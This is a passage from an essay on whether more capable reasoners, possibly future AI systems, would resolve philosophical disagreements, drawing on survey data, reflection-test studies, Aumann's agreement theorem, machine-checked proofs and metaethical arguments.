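That is a strong pull, though not an implausible one for a subject so close to people's faith. The other possibility is that the arguments for God are better than most philosophers realise, and those who study them closely discover this. Bourget and Chalmers point out that the survey does not show the direction of influence.

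The same calculation for Newcomb's problem gives odds only about three times as high. Few people can have chosen decision theory because they already wanted to take both boxes, so training probably does change minds here, whether by improving people's reasoning or by passing on their teachers' view. The groups are also small, with only 48 respondents naming decision theory as a speciality and 55 naming gender, race and sexuality.

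### Whether the ablest philosophers agree

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers says that the most able philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest do. He means ability by some reasonably neutral measure, because counting only philosophers with the right views as able would make them agree by definition. He infers that few arguments for positive answers to these questions would persuade every competent person who began undecided. He does not extend this conclusion to ideal reasoners, because humans are too far from ideal.

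Chalmers offers this as an impression, without figures. The survey allows a crude check, because he and Bourget reported separate results for the 100 leading departments they used to track change since 2009, chosen mostly by their place in a ranking of graduate programmes. Among respondents who chose a listed answer:

| View | Leading departments | Whole survey |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 86% | 78% |
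| Compatibilism about free will | 73% | 66% |
| Physicalism about the mind | 69% | 62% |
| Moral realism | 70% | 70% |

Philosophers in the leading departments agree somewhat more on three of these four questions, so Chalmers's impression may be slightly too pessimistic. But these departments also have more British philosophers, more analytic philosophers and fewer theists than the survey as a whole, and some of the extra agreement may come from hiring people who already think alike. About three in ten philosophers in these departments still reject physicalism, and neither group comes near agreement on what makes acts right.

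### Reflection tests and personality

Psychologists measure one part of good reasoning with reflection tests, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, looked for links between scores on such tests and philosophical views in two studies, with 594 and 705 participants. Just under half of them had a doctorate in philosophy or were candidates for one. In the second study, participants answered 14 newer reflection questions and rated their views on 19 PhilPapers questions on a scale from −2 to 2.

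A correlation r between test scores and a view shows which way high scorers lean. It also gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement would remain if everyone had the same score. If the relation is linear, the spread of opinion among people with equal scores is √(1 − r²) times the spread in the whole group. The second column below gives the resulting reduction in spread.

| View | Correlation with correct answers | Reduction in spread | After controls |
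|---|---|---|---|
| Theism rather than atheism | −0.35 | 6% | Link remained |
| Physicalism about the mind | 0.29 | 4% | Link disappeared |
| Scientific realism: science describes what the world is really like | 0.23 | 3% | Link remained |
| Compatibilism about free will | 0.11 | Under 1% | Too weak to test |
| Moral realism | 0.08 | Under 1% | Too weak to test |
| Deontology rather than consequentialism | 0.00 | None | Too weak to test |

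People who did well on the test were more likely to be atheists, but if everyone had the same score, the spread of opinion about God would shrink by only about a sixteenth. The spread of opinion about free will and ethics would shrink by almost nothing.

For the eight views most strongly linked to the test, Byrd controlled for factors including philosophical training, personality, gender, age, skill with logic and numbers, and a self-reported preference for open-minded thinking. Three links remained. Two concerned God and science, and the third concerned whether a name such as "Santa Claus" must refer to something that exists. The third link looks fragile, since it ran the other way in the first study, before Byrd added the word "dolphin" to the version of the question for people without philosophical training.

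The strength of the remaining links is also hard to judge, because Byrd entered the number of correct answers and the number of tempting wrong answers into the same calculation. These scores nearly mirror each other, so the calculation cannot cleanly separate their effects. All the factors together, including training and personality, accounted for 17% of the variation in views about God, 9% in views about the mind and 6% in views about science.

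Byrd also considers why reflection is linked to atheism in some countries and hardly at all in others. One possible reason he suggests is that reflective people question whatever their own community takes for granted. If so, reflection could move people in different societies in different directions, and there would be no reason to expect them to reach the same view.

Differences in personality might also explain why capable people disagree. William James thought that philosophers' temperaments influence them more than their arguments do. Yaden and Anderson tested this idea in *The psychology of philosophy*. They emailed 3,683 people, mostly at leading philosophy programmes, and advertised their survey online. They kept complete answers from 314 professional philosophers, 264 of them professors, and found little or no sign that personality or demographic traits such as age and gender predict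 philosophical views.

Some other traits did predict philosophers' views. Philosophers with more interest in numbers more often favoured physicalism and consequentialism. Those with lower well-being more often denied free will, and those who had used psychedelics or marijuana tended to think that morality and beauty are subjective. Philosophers who reported a transformative or self-transcendent experience were more likely to believe in God. These are only correlations. Such an experience might lead people to believe in God, but belief in God might also lead them to describe an experience as transcendent.

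Yaden and Anderson set a strict threshold to guard against chance findings. In their sample of 314, a correlation had to be at least about 0.19 to pass it, so the study could easily have missed weaker links. Bourget and Chalmers, with many more respondents, found some modest links with age and gender. For example, younger philosophers were more likely to favour veganism (0.27), and women were less likely to favour capitalism (−0.19). Anderson said in Vice's *How Who You Are Influences What You Think Is True* that the question of demographics was still unsettled.

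### Whether the order of questions sways philosophers

A good reasoner's answer to a moral question should not depend on which question came before it. Researchers often test this with two stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first, you can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Experiments had already shown that the order of the stories affects the answers of people without philosophical training. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found order effects among professional philosophers too, in a 2012 paper and again in 2015 in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

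Bourget and Chalmers found the same effect in their survey. Among respondents who took a side, 89.2% of those who saw the switch story first would turn the trolley, compared with 77.5% of those who had already seen the footbridge story. The difference came almost entirely from people who refused to push the man. Of these, 83.6% would turn the trolley if they saw the switch story first, but only 67.1% if they saw the footbridge story first. Perhaps some felt they should refuse again after just refusing to kill one person to save five.

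This gap of almost 12 points is twice the gap between specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right, and other philosophers on the same question (87.8% against 82.1%). It may also explain part of an apparent change of mind among philosophers who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. The share of them who would turn the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, but only the 2020 survey included the footbridge story.

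Order seems to matter much less for the big questions. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, including one on the mind and one on God, and found no significant effect in either direction. They then checked all 9,900 possible ordered pairs. At their strict threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, and they found two. One was the trolley effect, and the other linked two questions with no obvious connection. So although philosophical training does not remove order bias, this bias probably explains little of the long disagreement over mind, free will or God. Most philosophers have held their views on those subjects for years, and the last question they read is unlikely to shift them.

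### What human comparisons can show about abler minds

Reflection tests measure whether people notice a trap in a problem that has a short, known solution. Philosophers also need to find hidden premises, invent useful distinctions and judge which of two theories to give up when both have drawbacks. A person might get a perfect score and still be poor at these other tasks. The test in Byrd's second study also has a low ceiling. The average participant answered 9.82 of the 14 questions correctly, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.2, so a perfect score lies only about 1.3 standard deviations above average.

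Extending Byrd's trends to much abler reasoners would be rash. If the trends continued, people about five standard deviations above average would, on average, fully accept physicalism, and people about twelve above would fully accept compatibilism. No human is that far above the rest, and the physicalism trend vanished once Byrd controlled for other factors. A trend among humans also might not continue for a different kind of mind.

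The range of human ability may also be too narrow to show that ability increases agreement, even if it does. Chalmers suggests that major progress might become possible only past a certain level of philosophical sophistication. Below that level, better philosophers might disagree as much as worse ones. Similarly, the brightest ten-year-olds in a class might disagree as widely as their classmates when guessing the answer to a calculus problem that an older student could solve.

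The human evidence counts against the idea that each modest gain in reasoning ability brings philosophers noticeably closer to agreement on the big questions. Agreement rises only slightly with ability on questions about the mind and not at all on some others, and selection could explain much of the rise. But neither this evidence nor the long history of disagreement shows whether resolving these disputes would take more ability than any human has or whether no amount would be enough. To find out, we would need reasoners whose abilities differ far more than people's do, as those of successive AI systems might.

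## What better reasoning can and cannot settle

Logic and probability theory let us work out fairly exactly how much even a perfect reasoner could conclude from an argument, without comparing people of different ability. The results suggest that better reasoning would end some disputes and only make others more precise.

### Decisive arguments

Chalmers calls an argument decisive if the community, apart from a few outliers, treats every premise and step as undeniable or thinks denying them would have enormous drawbacks. Mathematicians begin with axioms that almost all of them accept, and scientists with observations that others can repeat. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers claims that philosophers have few decisive arguments for strong conclusions, and almost none for a positive answer to a big question.

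An old argument about free will illustrates the difficulty:

1. Earlier causes fix everything a person does.
2. If earlier causes fix what a person does, that person could not have acted otherwise.
3. Nobody who could not have acted otherwise acts freely.
4. Therefore nobody acts freely.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Libertarians about free will reject the first, because they think earlier causes leave some choices open. Compatibilists reject the second or the third. Harry Frankfurt gave them an argument against the third by imagining a man who decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that somebody else stood ready to force him if he hesitated. The man could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems responsible. Some opponents of compatibilism then changed their position and now hold that a free person must be the true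 source of the act, and that earlier causes prevent this whether or not the person had alternatives.

Chalmers thinks most philosophical arguments end with the general view under attack surviving in a more careful form. The argument eliminates one version of the view, and its supporters learn what they must accept to avoid the attack. The same thing then happens to the new version. He calls the result "sophisticated disagreement" and says that major views such as compatibilism and dualism (the view that the mind is not wholly physical) rarely disappear.

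Scientists can also protect a theory from evidence by adjusting their background assumptions. But they often reject the adjusted theory as untenable, whereas philosophers can usually revise a criticized view in a way their colleagues consider respectable.

Philosophers have appealed to the authority of science and mathematics, but a result from either field supports a philosophical conclusion only with a further premise. Suppose neuroscientists found that one kind of brain activity accompanies every pain. To conclude that pain is that activity, a physicalist would need a premise, perhaps that two things are identical if they always occur together and treating them as one gives the simplest theory. A dualist can accept all the neuroscience, deny this premise, and propose that a law of nature links pain to the brain activity.

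### Why negative results come more easily

Chalmers's main examples of success are negative. The first is Gettier's counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

Chalmers's second example, which he offers more tentatively, is a proof by David Lewis about statements that contain "if". A tempting theory equates the probability of "if A, then C" with the probability of C given A. Consider a fair die and the statement "if it landed on an even number, it landed on six". One of the three even numbers is six, so the theory gives the statement a probability of 1/3. Now suppose that you are about to learn whether the die landed on six. If it did, the theory gives the statement a probability of 1. If it did not, the theory gives it 0. The probability today should equal the average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is:

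(1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0) = 1/6

The theory therefore implies that the probability is both 1/3 and 1/6. Lewis proved that the same contradiction arises for almost any pair of statements. Some philosophers still kept a version of the theory by denying that "if" statements are true or false in the ordinary way, which means such statements have no ordinary probability of being true.

Lewis and van Inwagen both claimed that philosophy has no knockdown arguments, as Ballantyne recounts in *Knockdown Arguments* (2013). Lewis allowed that Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel might be exceptions. Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems damaged one philosophy of mathematics. Chalmers informally asked philosophers over the internet for arguments that nearly everyone accepts. They suggested more than a dozen, including the objection that simple utilitarianism would let a surgeon kill one person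 to give organs to several others. Most of the suggestions, like Gödel's theorems, counted against a fairly specific view. One of the few positive arguments was Descartes's, that he must exist because he is thinking, and it hardly answers a big question.

One counterexample refutes a general theory, but to establish a theory by elimination, a philosopher must refute every rival, including those nobody has thought of. The failure of ten theories of knowledge does not show that an eleventh is true. More capable reasoners could search for rivals more thoroughly, and might sometimes prove that a list of options is complete. "Either everything about the mind is physical or something is not" is a complete list, but each option has so many versions that refuting a few does not settle which option is true.

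### Whether ideal reasoners would still deny premises

Whether a premise can be denied depends on who is judging it. Opponents might reject it out of loyalty or confusion, but perfect reasoners would not reject it for those reasons. Van Inwagen therefore proposes a test that removes such faults. Hu describes the test in detail in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*

Van Inwagen imagines two debaters in front of an audience, all with the highest possible intelligence, perfect intellectual honesty, and unlimited time and patience. The audience starts with no opinion on the question and no wish for either side to win. An argument succeeds if one debater could use it to convince this audience, even if an equally good opponent does everything possible to rebut it and never gives in.

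But the audience comes from our own time and culture and shares its common beliefs. An argument that would have convinced an ideal audience in the eighteenth century might fail today. A successful argument can have a false conclusion if its premises are false beliefs that everyone shares. Passing the test would therefore not be enough to resolve a question, since resolving it requires a true answer.

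Van Inwagen believes that no known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis could convince ideal agnostics. Philosophers have long debated the famous arguments in conditions he considers close enough to ideal. If one of these arguments could convince ideal agnostics, he reasons, its conclusion would probably have far more supporters by now.

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are there any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, reject the test. They also argue that even if it is correct, disagreement among actual philosophers is not a good reason to think that every argument fails it. Chalmers agrees with this second point, which matters more for abler reasoners because an argument that human philosophers have rejected for centuries might convince better ones.

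Hu reconstructs their objection to the test itself. The best argument one could hope for would be obviously valid, with premises everyone knows. Perfect reasoners would already have drawn its conclusion, so none could start out undecided about it. There could then be no audience of ideal agnostics for this argument, and it would fail the test despite being flawless.

Hu replies that even a perfect logician can know two facts without ever considering them together. Most people know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people put flowers on graves, but few have concluded that people put reproductive organs on graves. An argument can bring together premises that its audience knew separately. Hu considers the objection that an endlessly patient ideal audience would have gone through all the combinations beforehand, and answers that an ideal audience needs such patience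 only during the debate.

This exchange points to something that faster reasoners could do. Take 1,000 commonly known propositions and suppose that checking one combination takes a second.

| Premises per argument | Number of combinations | Time at one per second | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166 million | 5 years | 2 days |
| 4 | 41 billion | 1,300 years | 16 months |

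If a big question has an unnoticed answer of this kind, a fast and tireless machine might find it. The calculation understates the time a person would need, because people know far more than 1,000 things, and noticing what follows from a combination often takes more than a second. But if the premises needed to settle the question are not commonly known, no search through common knowledge will find the argument.

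Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, call the test's standard too stringent, and Hanna (2015), in *Philosophical success*, proposes a different criterion under which philosophical arguments can succeed. Chalmers points out that an argument with a deniable premise can still sway an undecided listener. A lower standard makes it easier to call an argument good without making committed opponents any more likely to accept its conclusion.

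### Where reasoning starts

Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous. They begin with confident judgements about particular cases, look for general principles that fit them, and revise both until the two agree. A more capable reasoner could do this better because it could compare more cases and miss fewer conflicts.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Kelly and McGrath doubt that applying the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly is enough to make the result reasonable. They imagine someone who starts out convinced that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. Even if that person applies the method without error, the conviction could survive as part of a consistent system. Allowing only reasonable starting judgements would avoid this, but something other than the method would then have to identify them.

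A defender of the method could reply that a normal person with this conviction would also have many others that conflict with it, such as beliefs about the value of life, and that these would lead them to abandon it. That is plausible for a single odd belief, but less so when two people differ across a set of beliefs that support one another, as a lifelong theist and a lifelong atheist might.

### The scrutability thesis

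Chalmers is more hopeful about what ideal reasoning could achieve. According to his scrutability thesis, all truths follow a priori from the fundamental empirical truths about natural properties and laws. Roughly, someone who knew these truths could work out everything else by ideal reasoning alone, including the answers to philosophical questions.

If the thesis is true, disagreement has only four sources. The question may have no true answer. The parties may agree without realising it, because they use a word differently. They may lack some of the fundamental facts. Or they may be reasoning imperfectly.

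Each of these four sources could explain why people can deny premises of the argument about free will. Whether earlier causes fix everything a person does is partly a question for physics, so people may dispute the first premise because they lack facts. They may dispute the third because they use "freely" in two senses, because nothing settles what freedom requires, or because one side has made a mistake that nobody has found.

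The thesis does not guarantee that anyone could learn the fundamental facts. If some basic feature of matter has no effect on any instrument, a perfect reasoner might never discover it. A reasoner also might not know when it had all the facts it needed.

Many philosophers reject the thesis. Some moral realists, for example, think that moral truths are additional to the natural facts, so even a perfect reasoner could not deduce from a complete physics that cruelty is wrong. Chalmers says the thesis could be modified by adding basic moral principles, and perhaps basic principles about what exists, to the starting truths. But even ideal reasoners may be unable to know which principles to add. If philosophical truths do not follow from any suitable starting point, he concludes, we should not expect even a community of ideal reasoners to converge on them.

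### Aumann's theorem and the starting point

Probability theory describes more exactly when perfect reasoners must agree. The central result, by the game theorist Robert Aumann, concerns two people who each assign a probability to the same claim. A prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

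Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and never describe it to each other.

The proof starts with all the possibilities that remain open given what is common knowledge between the two people. Whatever private evidence the first person might have seen within that range, her posterior must be the same number, say 70%, or it would not be common knowledge. Her average over the whole range is therefore also 70%. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since they share a prior, they average over the same possibilities with the same weights, so their posteriors must be equal.

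Econlib (2015), quoting the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, explains that people have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. The opinion of someone who shares your priors summarizes everything that person knows, so learning it is enough to remove any disagreement that came from having different information.

The theorem shows that if perfect reasoners knowingly disagree, one of its assumptions must be false, though it is sometimes taken to show that rational people cannot disagree. The proof assumes that people share a common prior and that each knows how the other revises beliefs. Better reasoners might come closer to meeting the second condition, but reasoning well does not guarantee a common prior. With different priors, the two averages in the proof use different weights and can differ.

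### A worked example

Suppose that a believer gives some claim odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and a doubter gives it odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. To revise odds correctly, you multiply them by that ratio:

Believer: 9/1 × 3 = 27/1, or about 96%

Doubter: 1/9 × 3 = 3/9, or 25%

Neither has made a mistake, yet they still disagree widely. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the doubter would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9 = 171. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would be more than enough, because 3⁵ = 243.

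Suppose instead that the believer thinks the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the doubter thinks the reverse.

| Situation | Believer | Doubter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| After one piece of evidence that both read the same way | 96% | 25% | 71 points |
| After five independent pieces that both read the same way | 99.95% | 96% | 4 points |
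| After one piece that they read in opposite ways | 96% | 4% | 93 points |

More capable reasoners would gather evidence sooner, and enough evidence nearly always brings people closer together if they agree on how to interpret it. If they interpret it in opposite ways, each new piece moves them further apart. Philosophers who deny a premise are often disputing the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is if one view is true than if its rival is. For example, a physicalist thinks close links between brain activity and pain are much more likely if pain is physical. A dualist who believes that laws connect the two thinks those links are about equally likely either way, so the ratio is about 1 and the links give the dualist little reason to change position.

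Greater reasoning ability would help two people resolve a disagreement if one of them had got the likelihood ratio wrong. It would also help if rationality allowed only one prior, because perfect reasoners would then all share it. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. In *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), Kelly argues that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If he is right, becoming more rational need not bring them closer to agreement.

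Chalmers's experience roughly fits this pattern. He thinks the argument he made with Andy Clark, that a notebook or other tool can be part of a person's mind, has won over more people than his arguments against physicalism. Readers had weak views about whether tools can be part of the mind but strong views about physicalism. This is one philosopher's impression, and he adds that the thesis itself may have persuaded as many people as the argument did.

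### Endless evidence

Economists have long known conditions under which different priors stop mattering as evidence accumulates, and have used that result to justify assuming that people differ little in their beliefs. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) examines the result with a model in which two people with different priors observe the same infinite sequence of signals. Their beliefs eventually agree under very mild conditions if both are certain how to interpret the signals, but may never agree if they are uncertain.

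Imagine a source that repeatedly answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a claim is true. If two people both know that it answers "yes" 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, they can eventually work out whether the claim is true from the share of yeses.

Suppose they do not know how accurate the source is, or even whether it tends to be wrong. After an endless run of answers, they know that it answers "yes" 60% of the time, and they can learn nothing from more answers. Each must judge how likely a 60% share would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. If both judge it three times as likely if the claim is true, the whole infinite sequence counts as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The believer stays at 96% and the doubter at 25%.

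*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by the same economists, shows that even a vanishingly small doubt about how the signals arise can leave people with substantially different final beliefs. This can happen in any model of this kind in which people would otherwise come to agree. Whether it does depends on the form of the doubt, and the paper works out the conditions.

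Philosophers use intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence about knowledge or morality without knowing how reliable those intuitions are, so collecting millions more might not bring two schools into agreement. A more capable reasoner would help more by testing their reliability. Experiments can sometimes do this, for example by showing that an intuition changes with the order of the questions, but none directly compares a moral intuition with the moral facts.

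### What a machine can check

Computers can already do one part of philosophical argument. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given axioms, or checks each step of an existing proof. If a philosopher states an argument formally, a theorem prover can show that the conclusion follows from the premises, so opponents can dispute only the premises.

Gödel left an argument for the existence of God that is unusually well suited to this treatment. He took "positive" property as a basic notion and stated axioms about it. For example, any property entailed by a positive property is also positive, and necessary existence is positive. He defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property and concluded that such a being must exist.

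In work published from 2013 onward, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated the argument into a form that theorem provers could handle. One program, LEO-II, found that the axioms and definitions in Gödel's 1970 manuscript contradict one another. The fault lay in his definition of a thing's "essence" as a property that entails all the thing's other properties. He omitted the requirement that the thing actually have the property. The contradiction then arises as follows:

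1. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, entails every property, so it counts as an essence of everything.
2. By Gödel's definition, a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences.
3. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing can exist necessarily.
4. Necessary existence is positive according to one axiom, and the other axioms imply that something could have any positive property.
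5. Therefore something could exist necessarily, which contradicts step 3.

The axioms in Gödel's original argument for God's existence are contradictory, so any conclusion follows from them, including that there is no God. The argument therefore proved nothing, although scholars had studied it for decades.

The logician Dana Scott had already circulated a version that included the missing requirement. The programs confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent and that the conclusion follows from them. But people still dispute the argument. Jordan Howard Sobel had shown that the axioms also imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened differently. Most people find that unbelievable, and defenders have proposed changes to the axioms to avoid it. Atheists can deny that being God-like is a positive property, or that the idea of a positive property makes sense.

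The machine checks established beyond reasonable dispute that one version of the argument fails and that another is valid. Neither result settles whether God exists. Careful human readers can overlook a contradiction in a page of axioms, and longer philosophical arguments, which philosophers rarely write in formal terms, probably contain many more errors of this kind.

### Impossibility proofs in ethics

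Ethics may be a better place for such help, because several of its best-known results are already theorems. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all have preferences that obey certain rules of rational choice, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result seems to support utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen objected that "utility" in the theorem is only a number that represents preferences, and need not measure how well someone's life goes. Deriving utilitarianism from the theorem therefore requires a further premise, which critics can deny.

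Other theorems show that a set of attractive principles cannot all be true. A well-known example, which builds on Derek Parfit's work and roughly follows Michael Huemer's version, compares three possible populations. The numbers measure how good each life is, with 1 for a life barely worth living.

- Population A has 1 million people at level 100.
- Population B has the same 1 million people at level 101, plus 99 million others at level 1.
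- Population C has the same 100 million people as B, all at level 3.

Four principles about these populations seem plausible:

1. **Addition:** B is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. **Equality:** C is better than B, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally.
3. **Transitivity:** If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
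4. **Quality:** C is not better than A, because C contains only people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three together contradict the fourth, so at least one of the four must be false. Huemer rejects the fourth and accepts that C is better. Others deny that adding people makes an outcome better, and a few reject transitivity. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved similar theorems from weaker premises, which made the conflict harder to avoid.

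The proof rules out only one of the sixteen ways the four principles could be true or false, the one in which all four are true. It also limits how confident anyone can be in them. The probabilities of four statements that cannot all be true add up to at most 300%, so somebody who was 95% sure of each must lower the total by at least 80 points, but logic does not determine how to divide that reduction among the four.

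Such a proof can even increase disagreement. Suppose two people treat the four principles as independent until they see the proof, and differ only in how sure they are of the first and the fourth. The proof then shows them that at least one principle is false. Each person's new probability that a given principle is false equals the old one divided by their earlier probability that at least one of the four is false, which is 28.5% for both people.

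| Principle | First person, before | First person, after | Second person, before | Second person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 82% | 80% | 30% |
| Equality | 95% | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| Transitivity | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Quality | 80% | 30% | 95% | 82% |

Before the proof, both people thought that C was not better than A, and their confidence differed by 15 points. Afterwards, it differed by more than 50 points, and the first person probably believed that C was better. Both accepted the same theorem and revised their beliefs correctly.

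AI systems have become very good at mathematics and could probably produce many proofs of this type, since the mathematics is often simple by a mathematician's standards and a program can check it. It is harder to find principles that people hold and whose conflict nobody has noticed. A proof checker cannot judge whether people hold the principles or whether the conflict is new, and a system that merely produced valid proofs would mostly restate known results or refute principles that nobody believes.

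A large collection of good proofs would still be useful. If the same principle appeared in twenty of them, someone could reject all twenty conclusions by giving it up, while anyone who kept it would have to reject another premise in each proof. Philosophers could then compare how much each position requires them to give up, which today they can only guess. Perhaps some positions would require giving up so much that nearly everyone abandoned them. But in Chalmers's experience, people who can reject single arguments for a thesis without giving up much can usually do the same with a collection of them.

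Even with a complete list of drawbacks, people would still have to decide how much each one matters. Someone who thinks it dreadful to prefer C to A and someone who thinks it merely surprising would read the same list and choose differently. A moral realist will say that one of them is weighing the drawbacks wrongly. An anti-realist can accept every theorem on the list and reply that nothing makes either weighting correct.

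## Questions that may have no fact to find

Anti-realists about ethics think there are no moral truths independent of the attitudes of the people who make moral judgments. If they are right, we have one less reason to expect more capable reasoners to agree about morality. Two laboratories that measure the charge of an electron with different instruments get similar results because the same charge acts on both instruments. If there is no independent fact about whether eating animals is wrong, no such fact can lead two people who reflect on the question to the same answer. They might still agree, but only because of something they shared from the start or some pressure that acted on both.

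Better reasoners would still reduce moral disagreement, because much of it concerns ordinary facts. Two people may differ over capital punishment only because one of them believes it deters murder, and evidence could correct whichever of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Some arguments against moral realism or moral knowledge do not depend on radical disagreement, but realists tend to agree that the radical kind is the most troubling for their view.

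Researchers have looked for real examples. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi people differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, and he did not think different beliefs about the facts could explain it. Later, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich drew on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and Cohen and Nisbett traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many of the South's early settlers came from herding regions such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge protected a family's cattle.

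Neither side of this dispute seems to lack a relevant fact. But nobody has shown that either side tested its views systematically, as the method of reflective equilibrium requires. A realist can say that the two sides would agree if they did. Doris and his colleagues concede that their case is tentative.

### The argument that rational people would want the same things

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that the demands of morality rest on what rational people would want. In outline:

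1. What a person has reason to do is whatever a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want them to do.
2. Fully informed and fully rational people would all want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
3. Therefore everyone in the same circumstances has reason to do the same thing, whatever they happen to want now.

Smith supports the second premise with history. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, and he thinks moral argument helped them reach agreement, so it should eventually do the same for today's disputes. He thinks the best explanation of this tendency to agree is that people have been discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. Michael Huemer argues similarly from the spread of liberal values over many centuries, and claims that people abolished slavery because it was unjust.

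Derek Parfit also hoped for agreement. In 1984 he pointed out that people have reasoned about morality independently of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to conclude that they will never agree the way scientists do. In 2011 he argued that the best versions of three rival theories (Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist) support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Critics reply that these defenders would still disagree about why wrong acts are wrong, which is a large part of what philosophers want to know.

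### Street's eccentric agents and Bostrom's machines

Sharon Street denies Smith's second premise. She is a constructivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that truths about what to do or value depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions, not on independent facts. In Street's version, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so someone who began with different values could have different reasons without being mistaken.

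Street defends this with imaginary people whose values are strange but consistent. Parfit invented one of them, a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain as anyone does, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this preference irrational in itself. Street replies that if the man's values fit together and he has all the facts, he has no reason to change them. She accepts that the same is true of a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing people for fun.

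Such agents may be harder to imagine than they seem. If the man starts to care about his pain at midnight, when Tuesday arrives, Street notes that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the Monday self scheming to make the Tuesday self suffer. If he stays indifferent even during the operation, one might doubt that he is in agony. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) proposes a third reading of the case beside the two that Street distinguishes. These problems suggest that consistency over time may rule out more preferences than one would expect. It is less clear that it rules out Caligula, whose cruelty need not conflict with anything else he wants.

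Christine Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she argues that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to valuing humanity, and that Caligula therefore contradicts himself whether or not he notices. If she is right, flawless reasoners would converge on a basic morality from any starting point, even though no moral facts exist independently of their reasoning.

Bostrom makes a similar claim about machines in his 2014 book. His orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A machine might far exceed humans at predicting and planning and devote all that skill to making paper clips. Smith could accept this, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at choosing means to an end, and a being could have plenty of that without being fully rational in Smith's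 sense. But Smith's argument would then offer little reassurance about AI, since engineers mostly measure and improve the skills Bostrom has in mind.

| Philosopher | Premise the argument needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Full information and rationality leave only one set of desires for any situation | An informed, consistent agent who wants something else |
| Parfit | Present disagreement comes from causes that people can remove, such as ignorance and the influence of religion | Disagreement that survives a long period of careful secular inquiry |
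| Street | Consistency and information are all that rationality requires, and an agent like Caligula can have both | Proof that anyone who reasons about what to do must value other people |
| Bostrom | Skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals to have | A final goal that agents reliably abandon as they become more able |

Bostrom's thesis is about what agents want, which may not follow from their moral beliefs. Philosophers called internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel some reluctance to do it, while externalists disagree. If externalists are right, the paper-clip machine could know every moral truth and still make paper clips, so its behaviour would not show that moral truths don't exist, or even that it had failed to find them.

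### Moral truth without agreement

Anti-realists often argue that if there were moral truths, rational and informed people would agree about them. Since some disagreements would persist even among such people, they conclude that there are no moral truths. Sarah McGrath rejects the first premise in *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), although prominent realists accept it too. She argues that realists are committed only to trivial claims about agreement. One such claim might be that people who had all found the moral truth would agree.

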